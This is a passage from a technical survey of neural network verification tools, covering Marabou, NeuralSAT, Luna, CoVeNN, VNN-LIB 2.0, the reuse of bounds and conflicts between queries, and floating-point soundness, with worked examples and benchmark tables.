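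2. **The solver looks for values.** At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the real ReLU outputs add up to 2. The solver can reach 2.2 by setting the outputs of p and q to 1.1 instead of 1, which violates the two ReLUs by 0.2 in total. No other choice of values has a smaller violation.
3. **The solver splits on m.** If m is inactive, its output is 0, so the outputs of p and q must add up to at least 2.2.
4. **New bounds fix more phases.** Neither of those outputs can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.2, and both neurons are active. But then s = p + q = 2x₁, which is at most 2. This case contains no counterexample.
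5. **The solver tries the other case.** If m is active, x₁ is at most 0, so none of the three outputs can exceed 1. Again p and q must each output at least 0.2 and are active. Now s = p + q + m = x₁ ≤ 0, another contradiction.

Three unstable neurons have eight possible combinations of phases. The solver needed only one split, because in each case the new bounds fixed the other two phases.

In step 2, Marabou now uses DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repairs. DeepSoI tries to minimise the total violation of the ReLUs. A total of zero means it has found a counterexample. If it can't reach zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

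Wu and colleagues also changed how Marabou represents a split. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the difference d = y − x is never negative. The neuron is active if d ≤ 0 and inactive if y ≤ 0. With d as an extra variable, a split changes one bound and adds no equation, so simplex doesn't have to rebuild its table of equations. This cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. Another change made bound propagation before the search about 60 times faster. Both figures are for parts of the program, so a whole run may speed up much less.

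When the solver leaves a case, it must also discard the bounds it derived there, because a bound that holds while m is inactive may be false once m is active. Marabou ties each stored bound to a level of the search and restores the older value when it backtracks.

### Better bounds at the start of Marabou's search

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tested how much Marabou gains from a stronger first set of bounds. Their method adds constraints that involve several neurons, like the joint constraints in the previous section, but only for a few neurons:

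1. Any method that relaxes one neuron at a time supplies bounds and linear relaxations. The experiments use DeepPoly.
2. A score adapted from a branching rule selects two or three unstable neurons in one layer.
3. The method generates joint constraints on these neurons, 4 for each set of slopes if there are two neurons and 20 if there are three.
4. It tightens the constant in each constraint, partly by splitting the selected neurons into phases.
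5. An LP solver uses all the constraints to tighten the neuron bounds, and the process repeats up to ten times.

The neurons p and q illustrate the fourth step. The upper line for each ReLU gives ReLU(p) − p/2 ≤ 1 and ReLU(q) − q/2 ≤ 1, so the sum of the two left-hand sides is at most 2. This sum equals x₁ if both neurons are active, x₂ if only p is active, −x₂ if only q is active, and −x₁ if neither is. All four values are at most 1, so the method can lower the constant from 2 to 1. This gives the joint constraint that gave r its true maximum in the previous section.

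Shmuel and Katz prove that the final bounds are never looser than those from the first step. The LPs include the negated property as a constraint, so the resulting bounds hold for any counterexample but not necessarily for every input in the region. As with BICCOS's cuts, a verifier can't safely reuse these bounds for a different property.

In the experiments, the method ran only before the search, because repeating it after every split would have taken too long. DeepPoly computed all later bounds. The table gives the number of MNIST robustness queries that Marabou solved, with the average time per solved query in brackets. A leaky ReLU scales negative values down instead of replacing them with 0.

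| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Joint constraints, few neurons | Joint constraints, nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
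| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Constraining a few selected neurons solved 99 more queries than using DeepPoly alone, but 65 of these were on the 8×100 network. Constraining nearly all neurons usually took so long that Marabou ran out of time, even with a limit of almost four hours. But this approach solved every query on the network with bilinear and softmax functions.

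The average times are hard to compare because each version solved a different set of queries. On many easy queries, Marabou was faster with DeepPoly alone because the search was short anyway. The 344 queries also provide narrower evidence than their number suggests, because when a network has 36 queries, all of them concern a single image. The experiments show that Marabou benefits from better initial bounds, but not that this method is the best way to obtain them, because Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work.

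### NeuralSAT and clause learning

Reluplex and Marabou follow a design called DPLL(T). It combines a logic solver, which assigns yes-or-no variables, with a theory solver, which checks whether any numbers fit the assignment. NeuralSAT, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, applies this design with bound propagation in the theory solver. The yes-or-no variable for each neuron records whether that neuron is active.

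The logic solver and bound propagation pass information in both directions. When the logic solver guesses a neuron's phase, bound propagation receives a new bound of 0 for that neuron and updates the bounds of the neurons after it. If the new bounds show that another neuron never changes sign, the logic solver sets that neuron's variable without guessing. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the current guesses conflict, and the logic solver records the conflict as a clause, a condition that every remaining case must satisfy.

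Suppose the solver is again looking for s ≥ 2.2 and starts by guessing that an unrelated neuron k is active. It then guesses that m is inactive, which leads to the contradiction in step 4. That contradiction doesn't depend on k, so the solver can learn the clause "m is active". It now sets m to active without guessing, and the new bounds produce the contradiction in step 5, which doesn't depend on k either. So no counterexample can exist, and the solver stops without trying the case where k is inactive. A search that didn't learn clauses would have to rule out both phases of m again in that case.

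A clause can also involve several neurons. For example, BICCOS's cut a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 corresponds to the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". Once the bounds show that neuron 1 is inactive, the logic solver sets neuron 3 to active, which gives bound propagation a new lower bound.

A clause saves the solver more work when it contains fewer guesses. One that contains all the current guesses excludes only the case the solver has just ruled out. In a large network, nearly every neuron in one layer affects the bounds in the next, so it can be hard to tell which guesses led to a contradiction. Wu and colleagues were still working on adding full clause learning to Marabou in 2024.

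### Luna

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN get their bounds from the same library, auto_LiRPA. It is written in Python, so it is awkward to call from a verifier in another language, such as Marabou (C++). Starting Python and its machine-learning library also takes several seconds. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna to remove these obstacles. It is the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN with a stable interface for other programs. Users can also call it from Python or the command line.

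Luna takes a network and an input region and returns a lower and an upper bound for each output. If the caller supplies a property, Luna adds it as a last linear layer and bounds that layer's output instead. It also computes and stores bounds for the hidden layers, which a case-splitting solver would need in order to fix phases.

Luna starts with interval arithmetic and runs the slower CROWN pass only for layers that still have unstable neurons. Only those neurons get an adjustable slope α.

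Optimising the slopes can make hidden bounds worse, because the objective includes only the output bounds. The optimiser may loosen a hidden bound to improve the output bounds for one step, which then makes more neurons unstable and loosens later bounds. Luna prevents this by intersecting each new hidden bound with the best one found so far. With a simple intersection, however, changing the slopes would have no effect whenever the older bound was tighter, so the optimiser would have no gradient to follow. Luna therefore uses the intersected bound in the calculation but computes the gradient as if it had used the new one.

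LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on the 11 benchmarks Luna supports, out of 16 from the 2025 verification contest. Both tools ran 20 optimisation steps, with a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows results for six of these benchmarks on a 40-core CPU; narrower bounds are better.

| Benchmark | Luna, average width | auto_LiRPA, average width | Luna, time (s) | auto_LiRPA, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
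| ACAS Xu | 867.4 | 882.9 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Approximated controllers (linearizenn) | 43.4 | 48.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 44.9 | 136.6 |
| Image classifiers (cora) | 12,073 | 12,068 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Malware classifiers | 5.42 | 5.42 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 208.0 | 213.2 | 18.6 | 45.0 |

Luna's bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five of the 11 benchmarks, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. Luna finished analysing 1,974 of the 2,004 problems, compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. Most of that difference comes from CIFAR-100, where auto_LiRPA ran out of time on all the larger networks. On a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast.

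Much of Luna's speed advantage comes from faster startup. On tiny networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. Subtracting these times from the CPU averages gives a rough estimate of analysis time. By that estimate, auto_LiRPA was faster on five of the 11 benchmarks, including the malware classifiers, but Luna was still more than twice as fast on CIFAR-100 and the lattice networks.

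This distinction matters for a verifier that computes bounds thousands of times during one search, because it loads the library only once. A quick start helps most with many short, separate problems. LeCates and Wu describe the integration of Luna into Marabou as ongoing work, so their results show how well Luna works alone and don't measure how much another verifier gains from using its bounds.

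### CoVeNN

Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory before the verifier finishes its first set of bounds. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) presents CoVeNN, which cuts the network into consecutive parts and gives each one to an ordinary verifier, so the verifier needs only enough memory for one part at a time.

Starting with the first part, the verifier computes bounds on the neurons at each cut, and these bounds define the input region for the next part. If the last part satisfies the property for every input in its region, the whole network does too. CoVeNN looks for cuts that few values cross and prefers late cuts and large parts, because every cut loses information.

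The first bounds are often too loose, so CoVeNN tries to improve them:

1. It searches for inputs that make each neuron at the cut as small and as large as possible. The resulting range is usually too narrow to be a sound bound.
2. It chooses a range between this one and the proved bounds, for the neurons with the widest ranges.
3. It asks the verifier to prove the new range. If the proof fails, the verifier's result still shows how far the range has to be widened.
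4. It passes the proved range to the next part and tries the property again, for up to four rounds.

In the paper's example, the first part has two outputs, with proved bounds of [−5, 5] and [−10, 10]. The search finds values in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so CoVeNN tries [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove that the first output y is at least −3, but it proves that y − (−3) ≥ −1, so y ≥ −4. Correcting every limit this way gives [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], which are tight enough to prove the property in the second part. The guesses can't make the result unsound, because CoVeNN passes on only ranges the verifier has proved.

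The evaluation covers seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Three of the networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and four are residual image classifiers. Each run was limited to one hour and used a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the number of properties proved.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, no refinement | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN |
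|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

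CoVeNN's advantage comes from networks that are too large for the other tools. On ResNet6, which fits into memory whole, CoVeNN proved as many properties as the verifier it used. The evaluation deliberately uses networks that current verifiers can't handle, so the total of 95 against 14 mostly reflects a memory limit and doesn't show that cutting a network makes verification more precise.

The refinement contributed 50 of the 95 proofs. Those 50 are all on the VAEs and ResNet18, while on ResNet12 and ResNet36 the first bounds did just as well. CoVeNN proved 83 properties when it tightened 64 neurons per round and up to 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because tightening the extra neurons used up the time. The choice of verifier mattered most on the VAEs, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support.

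As with the rolling-horizon method, the next part receives only intervals after the cut. Intervals don't record how the neurons depend on each other, and refinement can't recover that information. CoVeNN also returns only a proof or "unknown", never a counterexample. No tool in the evaluation disproved any of the 140 properties.

### What a shared format would have to contain

All these tools pass bounds through interfaces written for particular programs. A shared format would have to record each neuron's lower and upper bounds, whether they apply before or after the ReLU, and the input region for which they hold. If the supplier derived the bounds inside a case, the format would also have to record the phases the supplier had fixed. It would also have to record whether the supplier used the negated property, as Shmuel and Katz's method does, and whether the bounds hold for exact real numbers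 or for a computer's rounded arithmetic.

The closest thing to a common format is VNN-LIB, a language for giving properties to verifiers. Version 1.0 could describe only the inputs and outputs of a single network. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version that also covers hidden layers, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its formal definition. A user can now name the output of any operation inside the network and write constraints on it. These two lines, the first of which belongs inside the description of the network, limit one hidden neuron to at most −0.1:

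```
(declare-hidden Z float32 [1,2] "before_relu")
(assert (<= Z[0,0] -0.1))
```

The network's file gives separate names to the values before and after a ReLU, so it is clear which one a bound limits. The language also allows sums and "or", so it can express a joint constraint such as p + q ≤ 2, a clause, or a bound that holds only when another neuron is inactive. Each declaration states a number type, and a special type lets the verifier calculate as if all numbers were exact. One weakness is that the names of hidden values come from the network's file, so exporting the network again may break references to them.

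VNN-LIB 2.0 can therefore express a bound on a hidden neuron, but only as an assertion in a query, and it can't mark that assertion as already proved by another tool. The verifier checks whether some input satisfies all the assertions at once, so adding a sound bound doesn't change the answer and may help the verifier reach it sooner. An unsound bound can exclude a real counterexample, in which case the verifier's answer would be correct for the modified query but could be wrong for the original one.

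A user can, however, have a bound checked separately. To check the bound above, the user writes a query that keeps the constraints on the input and requires Z[0,0] to be greater than −0.1. If the verifier finds that no input satisfies the query, the bound is sound for that region. Checking several bounds takes either a separate query for each or a single query that joins the possible violations with "or". The verifier must also support hidden values, which the standard leaves optional.

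VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets users declare in a query that two networks are identical. Roy and colleagues expect this to greatly speed up proofs about two copies of a network, such as global robustness proofs, because a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. This reuse takes place within a single verifier, though.

The larger gap is that verifiers have no standard way to return the bounds they compute, because they answer a query only with "unsatisfiable" or an input that satisfies it. CoVeNN's refinement needs the numerical lower bounds from a failed proof attempt, and its evaluation used NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN partly because both make these available. A proposed extension to VNN-LIB would add a standard format for proof certificates, which might fill part of the gap, since Marabou's certificates already include some of the neuron bounds it derived.

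## When a supplied bound can be trusted: input region, case splits, rounding and proofs

A verifier that receives a neuron bound from another gets only two numbers, without the conditions under which they are safe to use. The bound holds for the network, input region and case splits that the supplier assumed, and for any smaller region or narrower case within them. Rounding can also make the bound slightly wrong, and the receiver usually has no proof that it is right.

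### Region, case splits and network

A bound that holds for every input in a set also holds for every input in any subset. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the neuron p = x₁ + x₂ of the small network lies in [−2, 2]. If both inputs are restricted to [−0.5, 0.5], those bounds on p are still sound, though looser than necessary. The bounds computed for the smaller input region, −1 ≤ p ≤ 1, are unsound for the larger one, where p = 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

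Case splits follow the same rule. The neuron t = 2x₁ + x₂ can reach 3 over the whole box but never exceeds 1 when p is inactive. A verifier can pass t ≤ 1 down to every case that keeps p inactive, but when p is active, the bound would wrongly exclude some inputs. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a verifier whose cases share a store of derived constraints, and proves that sharing a constraint is safe if it holds over the whole input region. A verifier can share t ≤ 1 across all cases by attaching its condition ("if p is inactive, then t ≤ 1"). It can also combine the bounds from both cases, but that gives only t ≤ 3, because t can reach 3 when p is active.

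A change to the network is more disruptive. If retraining turns p into x₁ + 1.1x₂, its range becomes [−2.1, 2.1] and the old bounds are unsound, even though the weight changed only slightly. The bounds must then be recomputed or widened by an amount that provably covers the change.

### Warm starting an integer solver

In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a MILP solver gains from reusing its work on an earlier, similar problem. They used the open-source solver SYMPHONY, which saves its search tree and cutting planes and starts the next problem from them. Whether this saved information stays valid depends on the same conditions as for neuron bounds. If the perturbation radius ε shrinks, all of it remains valid. If ε grows, some cuts and bounds may fail, and the solver may have to reopen cases it had closed.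 If the network changes, the solver can keep the shape of the search tree, but the saved bounds and cuts may no longer hold.

The multipliers that produce an LP bound can be reused even when ε grows, as long as only the constants in the constraints change. For example, suppose t = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ ≤ ε and x₂ ≤ ε. Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives t ≤ 3ε. The bound of 3 computed for ε = 1 is wrong for ε = 2, but the same multipliers give a correct bound of 6.

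Neuron bounds make it harder to reuse multipliers when ε changes. In the constraint y ≤ u·a, the bound u multiplies a variable, so a new u changes a coefficient and the old multipliers may no longer be valid. Bosman and colleagues avoided this problem by not using bound propagation. A verifier that recomputes its neuron bounds for every ε could reuse less, although for a smaller ε it could keep the old u, which is looser but still sound.

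Bosman and colleagues used three fully connected MNIST networks and ten images. They first solved each problem from scratch for many values of ε, with a one-hour limit, and then solved it again starting from a related problem. The table pools their averages over the three networks.

| What changed | Pairs | From scratch | Warm start | Pairs that became slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, both problems robust | 1,780 | 605 s | 41 s | 23 |
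| ε, both with a counterexample | 120 | 142 s | 731 s | 116 |
| ε, second problem had timed out | 191 | 3,600 s | 444 s | 0 |
| Image | 231 | 1,560 s | 230 s | 30 |
| Network | 133 | 978 s | 350 s | 43 |

Warm starting helped most when both problems were robust and only ε differed. The paper lists these pairs with the smaller ε first, so the solver probably moved from the smaller region to the larger one, where old results may not hold. When both problems had counterexamples, warm starting took about five times as long as a fresh start. Results were mixed when the network changed, and most of the average time saved in those cases came from problems that had previously timed out.

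These figures probably overstate the benefit. The reported times seem to leave out the first problem's solving time, and many pairs share the same few images. The table also seems to omit warm starts that timed out, since 474 runs from scratch timed out but the third row has only 191 pairs, all solved. SYMPHONY is a weak baseline, as Bosman and colleagues acknowledge, so a modern verifier might gain much less.

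The experiments also use an unproved bound. Converting the problems into a form SYMPHONY accepts requires upper limits on certain variables, and the program uses 100 when it finds no limit. If a variable could exceed 100, the encoding would exclude real behaviour of the network.

### Reusing learned conflicts

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, give a condition for reusing results from one query in another. A query asks whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given set of bad outputs. A second query refines the first if it uses the same network and both its region and its set of bad outputs lie inside the first query's. Any combination of neuron phases that is impossible in the first query is then also impossible in the second.

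In the previous section's example, the solver searched for an input with s ≥ 2.2 and learned a clause saying that the neuron m must be active, because s can't exceed 2 when m is inactive. The clause also holds for the query s ≥ 2.5, because any input with s ≥ 2.5 also has s ≥ 2.2. It doesn't hold for s ≥ 1.5, because s reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, where m is inactive.

The same condition applies to neuron bounds. A bound computed without the property remains valid if the network is the same and the new input region lies inside the old one. If the bound was computed with the negated property, as in Shmuel and Katz's method, the new set of bad outputs must also lie inside the old set.

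Elsaleh and colleagues added this kind of reuse to Marabou. A logic solver stores the impossible combinations from earlier queries and applies them to each new case, much as NeuralSAT does within a single query.

They first used it in a binary search for the largest ε at which a network is robust. The search moves ε both up and down, so each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. On 1,000 MNIST images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but they led to only about eight rejected cases or deduced phases.

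The speed-up was larger, 1.92 times, when Marabou split a difficult input region into smaller ones. Each smaller region lies inside the original, so Marabou can reuse all the conflicts it found there, even if the original query timed out. On 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

Reusing conflicts helped less in a search for the smallest set of pixels that determines a classification. After a successful proof, the next query frees different pixels, so neither region contains the other and the conflicts don't carry over. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts, and for those images the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

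### An upper bound just below zero

Rounding can make a bound wrong even if it was computed for the right region. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so computers round after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. Most verifiers use floating point but don't account for its rounding errors.

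To see how this can lose a counterexample, suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits. A neuron has four inputs, each between 0 and 1:

z = x₁ + 0.004x₂ + 0.004x₃ + 0.004x₄ − 1.01.

The true maximum of z is 1.012 − 1.01 = 0.002, when all four inputs are 1. Suppose the network's safety margin is 0.1 − 100·ReLU(z), and the property requires this margin to stay positive. At that input the margin is −0.1, so the property is false.

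The supplier computes an upper bound on z by adding the largest possible value of each term from left to right. The first sum, 1.004, rounds to 1.00. The next two sums also round to 1.00, and subtracting 1.01 gives −0.01. The supplier therefore reports that z is never positive.

The receiver fixes the neuron as inactive and replaces its output with 0. The margin is then always 0.1, so the receiver reports the property as proved. Exact arithmetic in the receiver wouldn't help, because its encoding no longer contains the counterexample. Intersecting the wrong bound with a correct one wouldn't help either, because the intersection keeps the smaller upper bound, which is the wrong one.

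The counterexample can also occur when the network runs on the same computer. If the program starts from −1.01 and adds the four terms in order, it gets −0.01, −0.006, −0.002 and 0.002, with no rounding.

### Verifiers fooled by numerical error

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced this kind of failure in CROWN. They built a network and set one neuron's constant so that the neuron's largest possible value was almost exactly zero. CROWN proved that the neuron was never active and that the network was therefore robust. Jia and Rinard then made tiny random changes to the input and found counterexamples in all five implementations they tested.

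They also found counterexamples to MIPVerify's robustness proofs on ordinary trained networks. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, used MIPVerify to find an input very close to the decision boundary, and then randomly changed the pixels by about 0.0000002. They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with the same five implementations of the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, they found an input that the running network misclassified although MIPVerify had verified the image as robust.

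CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove any of the darkened MNIST images robust, so it made no false robustness claims in that test. The protection that loose bounds give is accidental, as the specially built network shows, and it weakens as verifiers tighten their bounds.

A network can be designed to cause much larger errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a neuron whose largest value is ω + 1 − ω, where ω is a number such as 10¹⁷. The true value is 1, but if the computer adds 1 to ω first, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. MIPVerify missed the counterexample in every setting they tried, with each of three MILP solvers.

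They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in the MNIST network for which MIPVerify had reported a 4.38% error rate. Brightening the top-left pixel slightly made the network shift every label by one. Every correctly classified image then had an adversarial example within ε = 0.1, so the true error rate was 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

Changing every weight by a tiny random amount, up to a billionth of its size, usually exposed or disabled the switch. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues present this change only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

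### Outward rounding and sound constraint programming

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small safety margin, such as proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network can be designed to amplify a tiny error by any amount. In the three-digit example, the bound is wrong by 0.012, and the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 100.

Outward rounding, also called directed rounding, guarantees sound bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, 1.004 becomes 1.01, the next two sums become 1.02 and 1.03, and subtracting 1.01 gives an upper bound of 0.02. This bound is loose but sound, since the true maximum is 0.002. The neuron stays unstable, and the receiving verifier can still find the counterexample.

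Jia and Rinard note that the zonotope method DeepZ and the bound-propagation method DeepPoly already account for rounding in this way. But their guarantee doesn't cover rounding errors in an ordinary MILP solver that receives their bounds. In RefineZono, for example, the solver could return an improved bound rounded to the wrong side of zero, and the analysis would continue from an unsound value.

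*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) describes JET, a solver that uses outward rounding throughout. It stores an interval for every variable and repeatedly tightens the intervals using the network's equations, forwards from the input and backwards from the negated property. If no interval becomes empty, it tests the midpoint of the input box as a possible counterexample and then splits the box. JET needs no binary variables and runs on a GPU. Its neuron bounds, like Shmuel and Katz's, hold only for possible counterexamples.

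Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine small test problems. They switched off the attacks that verifiers usually run first, because an attack can find a counterexample that the verifier's proof method might miss. On two problems with known counterexamples, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported a proof for both on a CPU and for one on a GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT was wrong on both. PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU, but its GPU library doesn't allow control over rounding.

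JET found both counterexamples but timed out after five minutes on the other seven problems. PyRAT's sound CPU version settled only one problem, partly because switching the processor's rounding mode takes time. The results show that these verifiers can give wrong answers when attacks are off, but not that rounding was the cause in each case, since an ordinary programming error could produce the same wrong answers.

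With bound propagation, a verifier could limit this extra time. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the verifier could search for good slopes with ordinary fast arithmetic and then repeat only the final layer-by-layer calculation with outward rounding.

### Proofs of imported bounds

A proof certificate lets a small independent program check a result without trusting the verifier. For an LP bound, the certificate is a list of multipliers. To prove r ≤ 3 in the small network, where y_p and y_q are the ReLU outputs of p and q, the checker needs four inequalities:

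- y_p − p/2 ≤ 1
- y_q − q/2 ≤ 1
- p + q − 2x₁ ≤ 0
- x₁ ≤ 1

Multiplying the third by 1/2 and adding all four gives y_p + y_q ≤ 3. The checker only multiplies and adds fractions, so it never rounds. Gokavarapu uses exact-fraction certificates of this form for every bound and every rejected case, but only outlines how to test the method.

The first two inequalities are the upper edges of the triangles, and they hold only because p and q lie in [−2, 2]. If both neurons were wrongly given an upper bound of 0.5, the upper edges would become y_p ≤ (p + 2)/5 and y_q ≤ (q + 2)/5, and correct arithmetic would give r ≤ 1.2, although r can reach 2. The certificate therefore proves its result only if the neuron bounds it starts from are correct, so each imported bound needs its own certificate. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 is enough to prove p ≤ 2.

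MILP bounds are harder to certify than LP bounds. An LP certificate covers one relaxed problem, but a MILP bound depends on a search through many cases, each of which needs its own certificate. Marabou's proofs have this structure, with the cases arranged in a tree. They can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and producing them takes extra memory and requires switching off some of Marabou's optimisations.

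### Separating two proofs

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a way to make such proofs smaller. They verify a simplified network, called the abstract network, and divide the argument into two parts:

1. If the property holds for the abstract network, it holds for the original network.
2. The property holds for the abstract network.

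Together, the two parts prove the property for the original network. Marabou can supply the second part. The new work is on the first part, for abstract networks built by a tool called CORA.

CORA removes neurons whose values lie in similar ranges and replaces their effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, three hidden neurons have values in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA deletes all three and replaces their combined contribution to the output with an unknown offset in [−0.55, −0.45]. The resulting abstract network can produce every output of the original, and possibly others.

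Marabou's existing algorithm can handle the offset if the query either uses two inequalities in place of the output neuron's equation or includes the offset as an extra input with its own bounds.

For the first part of the proof, a checker goes through both networks layer by layer. It confirms that CORA removed the right weights and multiplied the deleted neurons' intervals by the right numbers. It doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, so it can be much simpler than CORA and use exact arithmetic.

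This check matters because the paper's own sample encoding for Marabou contains an error, giving the offset as [−0.05, 0.45]. At the centre of the input region, the two remaining neurons contribute 0.7, so the abstract output would lie between 0.65 and 1.15, but the original network's output there is 0.2. Marabou could produce a valid proof about an abstract network that doesn't cover the original's behaviour. A checker that recalculated the offset would reject the encoding.

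To save time, the method first tries to verify the abstract network without producing a proof, using any verifier. If this fails because the abstract network is too imprecise, the method refines the network and tries again. It produces the two proofs only after verification succeeds. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be smaller because the abstract network is smaller, but they have not yet implemented or tested the method.

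The same division would suit verifiers that exchange neuron bounds. One proof would show that the imported bounds are sound, and the other would show that the property follows from them. The first proof would be easy for interval arithmetic, because a checker can repeat the calculation with exact numbers, and feasible for LP bounds and bound propagation. For MILP bounds it could be very large, since each bound would need its own search tree. A certificate could omit any bound that the final proof doesn't use, but the verifier would have to record which ones it used. If the final proof used cuts such as those in BICCOS, the certificate would also need proofs of the cases they came from.

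### The network that actually runs

Even a complete proof of this kind would describe a network that computes with exact numbers. The deployed network rounds, and it may add numbers in a different order on a CPU than on a GPU. Jia and Rinard therefore argue that a verifier should state which implementations its results cover. They also suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps large enough for the program to round away any numerical error. The verifier and the deployed network would then agree exactly, but the network would have to be trained for this restriction.

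Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems. Without special models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 problems, running out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo reported ten false properties as true.

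Slides from Continental (2026) describe two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that bound the result for any order of the floating-point operations. According to the slides, only these two can bound the effect of hidden switches that rely on rounding. Publication was still in preparation in February 2026. Neuron bounds from such a verifier would cover the deployed network's rounding, but the final guarantee would hold only if the receiving verifier also accounted for rounding in every later step.

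## Verifiers that help each other without passing neuron bounds

Verifiers can also be combined without exchanging anything. A user runs several of them, called a portfolio, on the same problem and takes the first answer. A portfolio needs no shared format for bounds, but it helps only if its members succeed on different problems.

MIPVerify's first experiments were an early sign that verifiers can help each other without passing neuron bounds. Combining MIPVerify with the semidefinite verifier in a portfolio would have settled 372 of the MNIST images on which MIPVerify timed out. However, the network was trained with a semidefinite relaxation, which favours that kind of verifier, so the example probably overstates how often this happens.

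### The Leiden comparison

König's (2025) Leiden University thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. It used 100 images for each network, and ε was 0.012 in the main test. Five of the verifiers ran on a single CPU core and three on a GPU, all with default settings and a limit of one hour per problem.

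The thesis measures what each verifier adds to a portfolio V by its marginal contribution, the number of problems that the portfolio would lose without it:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

where s counts the problems that at least one member solves, by a proof or a counterexample. This measure can undervalue a good verifier. If two verifiers solve the same 100 problems and nothing else, each has a marginal contribution of zero, although the portfolio needs one of them. König therefore also computes the Shapley value, which averages a verifier's contribution over every order in which the members could join. In this example, each verifier would get 50.

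The table covers the networks that use only ReLUs, with 2,500 problems per dataset. "Only" is the number of problems that no other verifier on the same type of hardware solved.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, solved | MNIST, only | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
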